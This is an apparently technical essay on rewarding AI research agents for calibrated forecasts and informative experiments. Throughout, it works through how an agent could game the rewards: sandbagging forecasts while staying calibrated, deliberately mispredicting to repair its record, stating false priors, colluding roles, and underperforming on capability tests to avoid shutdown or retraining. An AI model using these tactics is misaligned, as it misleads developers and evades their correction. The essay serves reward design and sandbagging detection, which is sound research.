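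An agent can also repair a bad record. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes an incentive to mispredict later events on purpose to cancel out past errors. Suppose only seven of the ten changes an agent rated at 0.9 helped. If it then gives 0.9 to twenty changes it knows will help, its record at that rating becomes 27 out of 30, or exactly 90%. A developer can remove this incentive by scoring a random subset of the forecasts. But the paper also finds that U-Calibration, a measure meant to protect people who base decisions on forecasts, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Scoring random subsets doesn't fix that by itself. The gains from dishonesty can be large. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a case in which an honest forecaster's distance from calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number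 of forecasts, while another algorithm's distance grows far more slowly.

Sandbagging becomes more attractive if the agent benefits from what the developer does with its forecasts. Suppose the developer funds a full-scale run whenever the forecast is at least 0.6, and the agent's reward rises with the number of runs. An honest agent gets funding for half of its proposals. A sandbagging agent forecasts 0.6 for all the promising changes and for 60% of the unpromising ones, and 0.1 for the rest. Of the changes it rates at 0.6, 60% help, so the agent is perfectly calibrated, and the developer funds 80% of its proposals.

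Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove how much a forecaster can withhold and still pass a calibration test. In their model, the forecaster knows the true probabilities and faces a heavy penalty for failing. If the process it forecasts is statistically stable, it can pass in the long run with any forecasts that blend the true probabilities in the right proportions, as the funding example does. It can't pass with forecasts more extreme than its knowledge supports. In one of their examples, a financial platform knows whether the market has a 95% or a 5% chance of rising. It does best by announcing 85% or 15%, because vaguer forecasts keep users on the platform for longer.

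A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that it can be calibrated on any sequence of events if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains why it needs the randomness. An opponent who controls the weather and can predict the forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster picks at random between, say, 30% and 60% and the opponent must act before seeing the choice.

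Jain and Perchet's proof of the guarantee starts with a forecaster that knows the probability of rain each day. It can announce the nearest value on a fine grid of permitted forecasts, so the grid's spacing limits its error. A theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell implies that, because a good forecast exists for every known probability, a forecaster that doesn't know the probability can also succeed with a randomized strategy. The recipe agent has an easier task because it has no opponent. If the success rate is stable, it can become calibrated by always forecasting the share of earlier changes that helped, without reading the new proposals.

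### Scoring each forecast

Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that expertise should be identified by the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small. Rewarding each forecast by its Brier score removes the incentive to sandbag for the sake of calibration. If the recipe agent always forecasts 0.5, it worsens its expected Brier score by 0.16 per forecast, the square of the distance between 0.5 and what it believes. Blending worsens the expected score by the variance of the true probabilities within each group, which is 0.12 for the agent that forecasts 0.7 and 0.3 in the table. Repairing the record no longer works either, because a later forecast can't change the score of an earlier one.

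However, the Brier score doesn't show whether the developer can take the agent's probabilities at face value. Hartline and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's squared error may not shrink however much data the developer collects. A mean squared error of 0.21 could come from an honest agent working on changes that help with probability 0.7 or 0.3, or from an agent withholding what it knows about changes that are easier to predict. To learn whether claims made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the developer still has to check calibration separately, which can be done without rewarding the agent for it.

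Another option is a calibration measure from Hartline and colleagues that rewards honesty. For each boundary between 0 and 1, it splits the forecasts into those below the boundary and those above. On each side, it squares the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of successes. It adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of forecasts. The forecaster's error is the average of this result over all boundaries. If the experiments are independent random draws, a forecaster minimizes its expected error only by being honest.

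The incentive is weak, though. If each change is equally likely to come from either of the recipe agent's groups, the expected error over n forecasts is 0.09/n for the honest agent and 0.25/n for the agent that always forecasts 0.5. After 100 forecasts, these are 0.0009 and 0.0025. Both errors approach zero as n grows, as they must under any calibration measure, because both agents are calibrated. Under the Brier score, the expected difference between the agents stays at 0.16 per forecast.

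### Rewarding growth in belief

In a long investigation, a developer may want to reward each step that brings the agent closer to the answer. Let b_t be the probability the agent gives to the correct answer after step t, and let the reward for that step be log(b_t / b_(t−1)). When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate beliefs cancel:

Σ log(b_t / b_(t−1)) = log b_T − log b_0

The reward is the log score of the agent's last forecast minus the log score of its first, so the agent can earn more by making its first forecast worse. An agent that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 at the start and 0.9 at the end earns ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats. If it states 0.02 at the start instead, it earns ln(0.9/0.02), or 3.81 nats, for the same work. An agent can likewise increase Bayesian surprise by stating a false prior.

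Auzina and colleagues' training method for Twenty Questions, ΔBelief-RL, uses a modified form of this reward. It improved the 4-billion-parameter model and also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 24.8%, compared with 16.5% for training on the outcome alone. The larger model also did better on games it had not trained on, solving murder mysteries 28.5 percentage points more often than its counterpart. Both trained models beat the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, which guessed the word 14.4% of the time. But that comparison makes the trained models look better than they are, because the game counts any question that mentions the secret word as a correct guess, and they learned to add lists of candidates to their questions.

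ΔBelief-RL reads the belief from the model's word probabilities after a short prompt that begins "Is the secret", so the model can't simply claim a belief of 0.02. Before training on this signal, Auzina and colleagues checked that it was useful by having models generate eight questions at each turn and keeping the one whose answer raised the belief most. Success rates went up.

A low starting belief also gives no attempt an advantage over the others. The sixteen attempts that training compares share the same b_0, as in Hu and colleagues' method. Subtracting the group's average reward therefore cancels b_0, though not exactly, because ΔBelief-RL counts decreases in belief as zero. Suppose two attempts end the first turn at 0.1 and 0.3. If both started at 0.2, they earn 0 and 0.41, but if both started at 0.02, they earn 1.61 and 2.71. The lower start changes the gap between them, but neither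 attempt can get ahead by lowering a belief that they share.

After the first turn, the attempts no longer share a belief, and an agent could increase its total reward by lowering its belief and then raising it again. ΔBelief-RL's training makes this harder to learn because it credits each turn's belief reward only to the text written in that turn, so text that lowers the belief gets no reward for the later recovery. A developer who selected the attempts with the highest total reward would still favour those in which the belief dipped.

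The starting belief can still drift during training, because the model being trained is also the one used to measure it. Auzina and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, after finding that it made no noticeable difference to success rates. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a similar reward, based on the trained model's own probabilities. *CIGPO* (2026) prevents this drift by using a frozen model to compute the probability of the correct answer, given the question and the evidence read so far. However, a frozen model may undervalue evidence that the agent has since learned to understand.

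All of these safeguards depend on a known correct answer, which open research questions lack.

### Beating one's own record

A developer may also reward an agent for doing better than it forecast. If the recipe agent expects a change to raise accuracy by 2 points, it can forecast 0.5 and collect a reward for the other 1.5 points. Economists study a related problem called the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back output because managers raise their quota after a good month.

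An agent can do the same with the quality of its forecasts. Suppose the developer computes the recipe agent's mean squared error in each round of experiments and rewards any reduction from the previous round. The developer compares the first round with 0.25, the error an agent would get by always forecasting 0.5. The table shows total rewards over eight rounds.

| What the agent does | Gains rewarded, losses deducted | Only gains rewarded | One point for each new record |
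|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all it knows in every round (0.09 each time) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Reveals a little more each round (0.23, 0.21, and so on to 0.09) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 8 |
| Alternates between all it knows and always 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

If the developer deducts losses, the sum telescopes and the agent gains nothing by holding back. If the developer ignores losses, the agent can earn more reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. If the developer awards a point for each new record, the agent earns the most by revealing its knowledge as slowly as possible. In each case the agent can stay calibrated by blending its forecasts, so a calibration test wouldn't detect this.

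A proper score on each forecast doesn't solve this if good scores change what happens to the agent later. Suppose the developer moves any agent with a mean squared error below 0.15 to a harder series, where changes help with probability 0.7 or 0.3. The honest recipe agent gets 0.09 in the first round and 0.21 in each of the next nine, an average of 0.198. If it instead forecasts 0.8 and 0.2, and swaps the two for one change in eight, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its error is 0.16. It therefore stays on the easy series and gets a better average than it would by forecasting honestly. To remove this incentive, the developer has to assign experiments independently of the agent's scores or compare those scores with the scores of a reference forecast for the same experiments.

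*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar trade-off in safety testing. In its model, an agent motivated to score highly takes 50 tests of dangerous capability. If its total score exceeds a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise, it can act without supervision afterwards. With a lenient limit, the optimal agent chooses its highest-scoring action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then switches to a mix of weaker ones. With a strict limit, it holds back sooner. The longer the unsupervised period, the more the agent gives up during the tests. These agents are mathematical optimizers that know the rules, so the results show when sandbagging is optimal but don't measure how often language models do it.

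### Testing for withheld knowledge

One test for sandbagging on capability evaluations, where a model hides what it can do, draws on clinical psychology. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to underperform on questions with ten options. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected by chance. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction, and the third shifted its answers towards the middle options, wherever the correct answer was. One model's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4% when it was told to choose the least likely answer, so at least one model could avoid correct answers but did not do so when told to underperform.

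A forecast can also be worse than chance. Suppose the recipe agent forecasts 0.1 for changes it believes will help with probability 0.9, and 0.9 for changes it believes will help with probability 0.1. Its mean squared error is then 0.73, compared with 0.25 if it always forecasts 0.5. This would reveal that it can tell the two groups apart. But an agent that always forecasts 0.5 looks the same as one that knows nothing, so checking for worse-than-chance scores would miss the sandbagging that a calibration reward encourages.

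Dyer and colleagues' statistical test uses only a sequence of scores, so a developer could apply the idea to an agent's forecasting record without access to its weights. But they tested it in simulations of their own model, and a forecasting agent could have different reasons for holding back.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. The auditors classified only one model correctly using transcripts, prompting and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when they could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

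A developer could try something similar with forecasts by training a copy of the agent on past experiments and testing whether it can separate likely successes from likely failures among new ones. This would probably take many more examples than exam questions do, because an exam question has a correct answer to demonstrate, while one experiment's success is compatible with a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9. The more examples the developer uses, the more likely the copy is to have learned something new instead of revealing what the agent already knew. The developer might therefore get better forecasts without finding out whether the original agent was sandbagging.

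## Why one score cannot reward both honesty and uncertainty

A developer would like the recipe agent to state its actual beliefs and to choose experiments whose results are hard to predict. Rewards for surprise encourage the agent to choose such experiments, but also to report false priors. The Brier and log scores encourage honest forecasts, but they give the agent a higher reward when it can predict the result. No formula can encourage both honesty and the choice of uncertain experiments if it computes the reward from the stated probability and the result alone.

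### The argument

Suppose the agent states a probability q that a change to the recipe will help. An experiment then shows whether it does, and the developer gives the agent a reward of s(q, 1) if the change helps and s(q, 0) if it doesn't. The argument assumes that the reward depends only on q and the result, and that the agent can't influence the result. It also assumes that honesty is optimal, meaning that an agent that believes the probability is p expects at least as much reward from stating p as from stating any other number.

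Keep the statement fixed and vary the belief. The agent's expected payment is

p × s(q, 1) + (1 − p) × s(q, 0)

which is a straight line when plotted against p. Each possible statement has its own line. An honest agent always gets the highest line at its belief, so its expected payment, G(p), follows the upper edge of all the lines together. Such an edge can bend upwards but never downwards, which makes G a convex function.

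The case of an even chance needs no geometry. An agent that believes and states 0.5 gets s(0.5, 1) half the time and s(0.5, 0) the other half. An agent that is certain the change will help could also state 0.5, and it would then get s(0.5, 1) every time. Since honesty is optimal, it must get at least as much by stating 1. The same goes for an agent that is certain the change won't help, so

G(0.5) = ½ s(0.5, 1) + ½ s(0.5, 0) ≤ ½ G(1) + ½ G(0)

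If a score rewards honesty, an honest forecast of 50% cannot have a higher expected score than the average for honest forecasts of 0% and 100%. To reward uncertainty, a developer would need the 50% forecast to score higher than either of them, so one score cannot reward both.

The convexity of G is half of a theorem that the mathematician Leonard Savage published in 1971. The other half is that every convex curve yields a rule under which honesty is optimal. Neyman explains that the rule's scores are the heights, at p = 0 and p = 1, of the tangent to the curve at the stated probability. For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p), and the tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.01 at p = 1 and −0.81 at p = 0. A forecast of 0.9 therefore scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't. Savage was writing about honest forecasts, so the conclusion about choosing experiments is an inference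 from his theorem.

Measures of uncertainty, by contrast, are concave. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), the statistician Morris DeGroot noted in 1962 that they must be if experiments are never to increase uncertainty on average. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) shows that an honest forecaster's expected loss under any proper scoring rule is a concave measure of uncertainty. This measure is entropy for the log score and p(1 − p) for the Brier score. Under any proper score, then, an honest agent's expected reward is the negative of some measure of its uncertainty.

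A developer can reward an even chance of success more than a certain failure by adding a bonus for success. With a bonus of 1 on top of the Brier score, an honest agent whose chance of success is p expects a reward of p², which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certain failure. But it expects 1 for a certain success, so the developer is again rewarding good results.

Tolerating dishonesty doesn't help either. An agent that states whatever maximizes its expected reward also gets the highest of the lines at each belief, so its expected reward is still convex. Suppose the developer rewards surprise and limits stated priors to between 0.01 and 0.99. A lying agent expects 2.31 nats from an experiment it regards as a coin flip, and 4.61 from one whose result it already knows. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses a general form of this point,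 which is that for any rule under which the agent always has a best report, there is a rule that makes honesty optimal and gives the same reward at every belief.

Liu and Saona mainly study risk-averse agents. In their example, an analyst believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success, states a probability q, and receives 100 × [1 − (q − y)²], where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Stating 0.75 yields 81.25 on average but only 43.75 if the project fails, while stating 0.5 guarantees 75. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will state 0.5. Liu and Saona work out which rules would keep such an agent honest. Their result implies that the value the agent places on an honest forecast is convex under those rules too, so the argument also applies to risk-averse agents.

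### Adding surprise to an honest score

A developer might still try paying for surprise and adding k times the log score to discourage lies. When an experiment settles the question, surprise is minus the log score, so the sum is

−ln q(true) + k ln q(true) = (k − 1) ln q(true)

The table shows what the recipe agent expects from this payment, in nats.

| Weight k | Believes 0.9, states 0.9 | Believes 0.9, states 0.1 | Believes 0.5, states 0.5 |
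|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 1.041 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.325 | −2.083 | −0.693 |

No value of k rewards both honesty and choosing the uncertain experiment. If k is below 1, an honest agent gets a higher reward for the uncertain experiment than for the predictable one, but it gets an even higher reward by lying. If k is 1, the reward is zero whatever the agent states. If k is above 1, the reward is a multiple of the log score, so the agent does best by being honest and choosing the predictable experiment.

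Rewarding the fall in entropy instead of surprise fails in a slightly different way. When the log score has weight k = 2, an agent that believes an outcome has probability 0.9 does best by stating about 0.79. With k = 10, it does best by stating about 0.88. The gap between the stated and believed probabilities shrinks as k grows but never disappears. The agent again prefers predictable experiments at both weights.

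### The pull towards predictable experiments

Under the Brier score, an honest agent expects a reward of −0.25 from an experiment it gives a 0.5 chance of success, −0.09 from one it rates at 0.9 and −0.0099 from one it rates at 0.99. If it chooses its own experiments, it can raise its average by testing changes whose effects are long established in the literature. Adding a fixed bonus for each experiment doesn't alter this ranking. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent would gain only from experiments it rates below about 0.11 or above about 0.89.

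Human forecasters face the same incentive on platforms that let them choose their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with a mean squared error of 0.09 should expect to raise it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will raise this forecaster's error however the question resolves.

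Whether training teaches an agent to pick predictable experiments depends on which attempts are compared. If all the attempts in a group forecast the same experiment, subtracting the group's average score largely cancels the effect of that experiment's difficulty. But if each attempt picks its own experiment, training will tend to reinforce the attempts that pick predictable ones.

A proper score rewards learning that happens before the forecast. If the recipe agent does the small run before forecasting the result of the full one, its expected log score rises by 0.105 bits, which is the small run's expected information gain. Its expected Brier score rises from −0.09 to −0.075. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) defines information gain for any proper score as the expected payment with the evidence minus the expected payment without it.

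Liu and Saona look for the rule that gives an agent the strongest reason to put effort into research before it forecasts, when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, they find an optimal rule whose payments depend only on whether the forecast is above or below the prior. If the agent isn't risk-averse and the research settles the question, the most a developer can offer it for doing the research is 0.5 when the prior is 0.5, and 0.1 when the prior is 0.9. Here an honest agent gains more from investigating the more uncertain question. This is consistent with the convexity argument, because the developer knows the prior and builds it into the rule. A developer who has to ask the agent for the prior can't do that, so the remaining remedies all try to get the prior from somewhere else.

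### Paying for improvement on a reference forecast

A reference forecast is a forecast of the same result by someone or something other than the rewarded agent. The developer can pay the agent's score minus the reference's score. This keeps the agent honest, because nothing the agent states can change the amount subtracted. If the reference gives probabilities r, an honest agent's expected payment under the log score is

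Σ p ln p − Σ p ln r = KL(p‖r)

and under the Brier score it is (p − r)². The table gives the log version. Its last column shows the reference's expected surprise, −Σ p ln r, which matters for the next remedy.

| Agent's belief | Reference forecast | Agent's expected improvement (nats) | Reference's expected surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
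| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

In the first row, nobody knows whether the change will help, and the agent earns nothing for testing it. In the fourth row, the chance is even, and the agent earns 0.511 nats only because the reference is overconfident. So rewarding improvement over the reference removes the advantage of results that everybody can predict, but it rewards better forecasts rather than uncertainty. The agent would earn most from experiments whose results it already knows, for instance from a private pilot run. Its forecasts would then be useful to the developer, but the agent would learn nothing from the experiments that followed.

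Prediction markets use the same principle. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) explains that under a market scoring rule, each newcomer who changes the current forecast pays what the previous forecast earns and receives what the new one earns. Sempere and Lawsen found several problems with relative scores on forecasting platforms that would also affect research agents. For example, a forecaster gains little by being right when the crowd is already nearly right, so someone protecting a high average will skip a question that the crowd puts at 5%, even if they know the answer is no. Adding up the improvements instead of averaging them removes this problem.

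If the developer subtracts the average score of several reference models, an agent can also earn a reward without adding information. Suppose two models forecast 0.3 and 0.7. Their average squared error is 0.29 whichever way the experiment turns out. An agent that copies the average forecast, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25, so it earns 0.04. The developer can prevent this by averaging the reference forecasts and subtracting the score of that average instead.

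Sempere and Lawsen also note that comparative scores give forecasters a reason to keep information to themselves, or even to mislead one another. A research agent would have the same reason to leave its best evidence out of any notes the reference model reads. To guard against this, the developer would have to give the reference model the raw results, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's notes.

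### Paying for the surprise of a frozen model

A developer can also drop the stated prior, so that the agent has no report to falsify, and reward the agent whenever a result surprises a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. The last column of the table gives the agent's expected reward. As with a false prior, this is the entropy of the agent's held belief plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, in this case from the frozen model's forecast to the agent's belief. The developer wants to reward only the entropy, but the divergence can outweigh it. An experiment earns 0.693 nats if the agent and the frozen model both give it an even chance of success, but 2.083 if the agent gives success a high probability and the frozen model gives it a low one. An agent that can identify the frozen model's errors can therefore collect rewards by confirming facts it already knows.

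Kriz and colleagues derive the same split for their Twenty Questions training. If the secret words come from a different distribution than the one used to calculate the reward, the realised reward equals the true expected information gain plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions from the two distributions. The model then gets extra reward for questions on which those predictions differ.

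The size of the problem depends on how much more the agent knows than the frozen model. In AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o both to propose hypotheses and to supply the priors, so the proposer's main advantage was its access to earlier results in the search. If a developer replaced the proposer with a newer model and kept GPT-4o for the priors, the proposer would also know about research published after GPT-4o's training cutoff.

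### Separating the forecaster from the chooser

The developer can also divide the work between two agents, rewarding the forecaster with a proper score and the chooser according to how much each result surprises the forecaster. This prevents the forecaster from picking easy experiments and the chooser from stating a false prior. However, the chooser still gets more reward from experiments whose results it can predict and the forecaster can't, just as it would with a frozen model. The forecaster therefore needs to know roughly as much as the chooser.

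The chooser and the forecaster also have to pursue their rewards separately. If the forecaster states 0.1 when it believes 0.9, its expected Brier score falls by 0.64, but the chooser's expected reward rises by 1.758 nats. Their combined reward rises, so a forecaster that maximizes the total will lie. If the developer uses the log score for the forecaster, the total is again surprise plus k times the log score, where k is the weight on the forecaster's score. Two copies of one model that share weights and train on their combined reward would in effect be a single agent, so separating the roles would achieve nothing.

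Even without collusion, a forecaster may care which experiment the developer runs. Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster with ties to the owner of the banquet hall. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster stands to gain, she can offset it with a payment that makes honesty optimal again. If she knows it only roughly, Boutilier can bound how far the forecast will stray from the forecaster's true belief, but he can't guarantee honesty in general.

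*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves a stricter result for stakes that only the forecaster knows. Suppose the principal asks only for a probability, and at least two different stakes, however close, are possible at every belief. If the payments make honesty exactly optimal in every case, the principal's decision can't depend on the forecast. Asking about the stake as well can let the forecast influence the decision to some extent, but the principal may have to pay extra to get truthful answers. A developer knows the part of the forecaster's stake that comes from the reward the developer sets, but may not know what other preferences the forecaster has learned in training.

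Cowgill also assumes that the truth comes out whichever action the principal takes. But an experiment that nobody runs has no result to score. A forecaster that considers an experiment's two possible outcomes equally likely expects a Brier score of −0.25 if the chooser runs it and 0 if the chooser rejects it. By stating 0.99, the forecaster can make the experiment look too predictable to be worth running, and nobody will discover the exaggeration. The developer could remove this incentive by running a random 5% of the rejected experiments and multiplying their scores by 20, so that the forecaster's expected score no longer depends on whether the chooser picked the experiment. This would require extra experiments, and the multiplied scores would make training noisier.

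### Computing the gain over a fixed set of hypotheses

The developer can also write down the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and how likely each result is under each hypothesis, then reward the agent with the expected information gain of the experiment it proposes. This reward depends on the experiment's design, not on its result or any probability the agent states, so the convexity argument doesn't apply. The reward does increase with uncertainty about the result that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

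Kriz and colleagues' work on sequential experimental design shows that this can work well. Their fixed list held 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer was for each animal. The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, then identified 43.3% of animals that were on the list but had not served as secret words in training. A version trained on the realised gain identified 34.0%. On celebrities, the first model identified 17.3% and the version trained on the realised gain identified 23.3%.

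Kriz and colleagues compared their external reward with Hartmann and colleagues' approach, which takes the reward from the model being trained. The external reward did better on animals, plants and countries, and about equally well on celebrities. This supports keeping the reward calculation separate from the trained model, although the two methods also differ in whether the model reasons before it asks during training. In a separate test, Kriz and colleagues trained a model on lists of 50 diseases from each of three specialties and had it question a simulated patient. Another model then made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 dermatology cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties outside the training. These gains represent about four and five more correct diagnoses, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

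The results depended heavily on the list. When Kriz and colleagues replaced a varied list of 100 animals with 100 mammals, the share of animals the model identified fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. With only mammals on the list, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of about zero, so training never rewarded one of the most useful questions in the game. The model trained on mammals was worse even at identifying mammals than the model trained on the varied list.

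Rewarding only the next step's information gain can also undervalue an experiment that makes later ones more useful. Kriz and colleagues built a small diagnosis task in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests will be informative. When rewarded only for immediate gain, the model preferred an ordinary test and could identify 30.2% of diseases after five tests. When the reward also counted the following step, the model learned to start with the test that shows which others are informative, and it reached 75.0%. They trained each version only once, but the task's design makes the reason for the difference clear.

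Writing the list of hypotheses is the harder problem in open-ended research. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that rewards of this kind match the true information gain on average if the prior matches the environment's real one, but that it is difficult to list the possibilities explicitly in rich environments with unknown structure. A developer can write down "the change helps" and "the change doesn't help", but not every reason why a training recipe might fail. Letting the agent extend the list would give it control over the prior again. For example, the full run earns 1 bit with two equally likely hypotheses. If the agent splits "the change helps" into three sizes of improvement and the program gives all four hypotheses equal weight, the same run earns 2 bits.

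## Experiments that are uncertain but worthless

An agent can report every belief honestly and still inflate its reward for information by choosing which experiments to run. Suppose the recipe agent trains the same recipe twice, with random seeds 1 and 2, and predicts which run will end with the higher accuracy. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the agent has no reason to favour either one. Its honest prior is 0.5, and the result gives it 1 bit. Testing the change to the recipe also takes two runs, one with the change and one without, but an agent that believes the change helps with probability 0.9 expects only 0.469 bits.

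The gap widens with the budget. Once the agent has settled whether the change helps, it can earn nothing more from that question, but it can go on to compare seeds 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. Twenty runs give it ten of these comparisons, worth 10 bits. If it ranks all twenty seeds from best to worst, it earns log₂(20!), or about 61 bits.

A few seed comparisons are useful because they show how much accuracy varies by luck, which a developer needs to know to judge whether a recipe change made a real difference. After a few dozen runs, the developer knows the spread well enough, and further comparisons only show which seeds won.

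Taking the prior from a frozen model doesn't stop an agent from earning reward by comparing random seeds, because the frozen model can't predict which seed will win either. Rewarding improvement over a reference forecast would remove the reward for seed comparisons, but it would also remove the reward for testing any promising change whose result neither the agent nor the reference forecaster can predict.

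### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers met a simpler version of this problem decades ago. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the error in its own predictions, so that it would go where it had most to learn. But if what the agent observes is random, like the static on a television, the error never goes away and the agent can collect the reward forever. This is called the "noisy-TV problem", after experiments that Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018. They put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error explored the maze less because the screen distracted them.

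Schmidhuber's second proposal, in 1991, was to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error after the agent's model trains on what it just saw. A model can't get better at predicting static, so in theory the reward for watching it should fade.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared these rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells each show a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a new random picture on every visit. After an agent had taken 35,000 steps, they measured how well its model predicted the fixed pictures. The table gives averages over five runs.

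| What the agent earns a reward for | Final error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the fixed pictures. The agent rewarded for learning progress did much better, but still worse than random movement, which works well on a grid without obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measure that relies on a single observation. Another likely cause is that training on a random picture makes the model fit that picture slightly better, so the agent is rewarded for progress even though the next picture will be different.

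Their own reward uses a second network, which learns to estimate how much error will remain at each cell once the model has finished learning. Subtracting this estimate leaves the error that the model can still remove. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time among the fixed pictures, compared with 42.6% for random movement. However, the second network estimates what this particular model will fail to learn, so if a real pattern is too hard for the model, the agent will stop seeking it out, as it would with noise.

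### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic. More evidence reduces only the epistemic kind. A developer can separate the two by rewarding only information about lasting parameters, the fixed quantities that determine how the world behaves. For a coin, the parameter is its probability of landing heads, θ. If y is the next flip,

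information about θ = H(y) − average of H(y | θ)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the flip. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. For a coin the agent knows to be fair, both are 1 bit, so flipping it earns nothing. If θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.721 bits, so the first flip earns 0.279 bits. The second flip earns 0.197 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. The agent therefore has a reason to flip an unfamiliar coin a few times, but little reason to continue.

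This calculation is intractable for large neural networks. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by training several prediction models on the same experience and rewarding the agent for going where the models disagree. After enough training on static, the models all predict the same average picture, so the disagreement disappears.

Joseph and colleagues tested seven methods on three tasks in simulated rooms, with and without a random distractor that responded to the agent's actions. With the distractor, five of the seven dropped to almost no successes on all the tasks. Only their method and the simpler disagreement reward it builds on kept solving them. Without the distractor, one of the methods that failed had solved a task about twice as often as theirs, so exploring well in a clean environment doesn't show that a method can cope with noise.

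### Settled facts that nobody needs

The comparison between seeds 1 and 2 has a fixed answer, unlike a coin flip. If the agent repeats both runs with the same code, data and hardware, and the software is deterministic, it will get the same two accuracies. The agent doesn't know the answer yet, so learning it is real information gain, and the remedies for noise don't reduce the reward.

| Experiment | Expected squared error beforehand | Error that learning can remove | Information about lasting facts (bits) |
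|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin known to be fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out which of two named seeds wins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Test a change believed to help with probability 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.469 |

The first two rows differ in whether the agent has named the seeds. The winner is a matter of chance if the seeds are unspecified, but naming them makes the winner a fact that anyone can check. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the agent won't run out of such facts.

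An agent can also create facts to investigate. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) considers an agent rewarded for how well an observer could reconstruct its actions from what it leaves behind. If the agent has a notebook, it can maximize this reward by filling the notebook with random symbols. Similarly, a research agent could have a program save random numbers to a file without displaying them, then investigate the file's contents.

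Discounting repeated findings doesn't help either. Joseph and colleagues subtract whatever information a plan's earlier steps already reveal. On one task without a distractor, their agent had about ten times as many successes as an agent rewarded only for disagreement. A similar discount could remove some of AutoDiscovery's repeated discoveries. But comparing seeds 3 and 4 doesn't repeat anything the agent learned from seeds 1 and 2, so it would still earn the full bit.

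Bhaskara and Wang's grid has the same problem. Their fixed pictures are arbitrary patterns of pixels, and the agent that did best was the one that learned most of them. This is a fair test of whether a reward ignores noise, but it can't show whether the reward leads an agent to anything worth knowing, because the grid contains nothing worth knowing.

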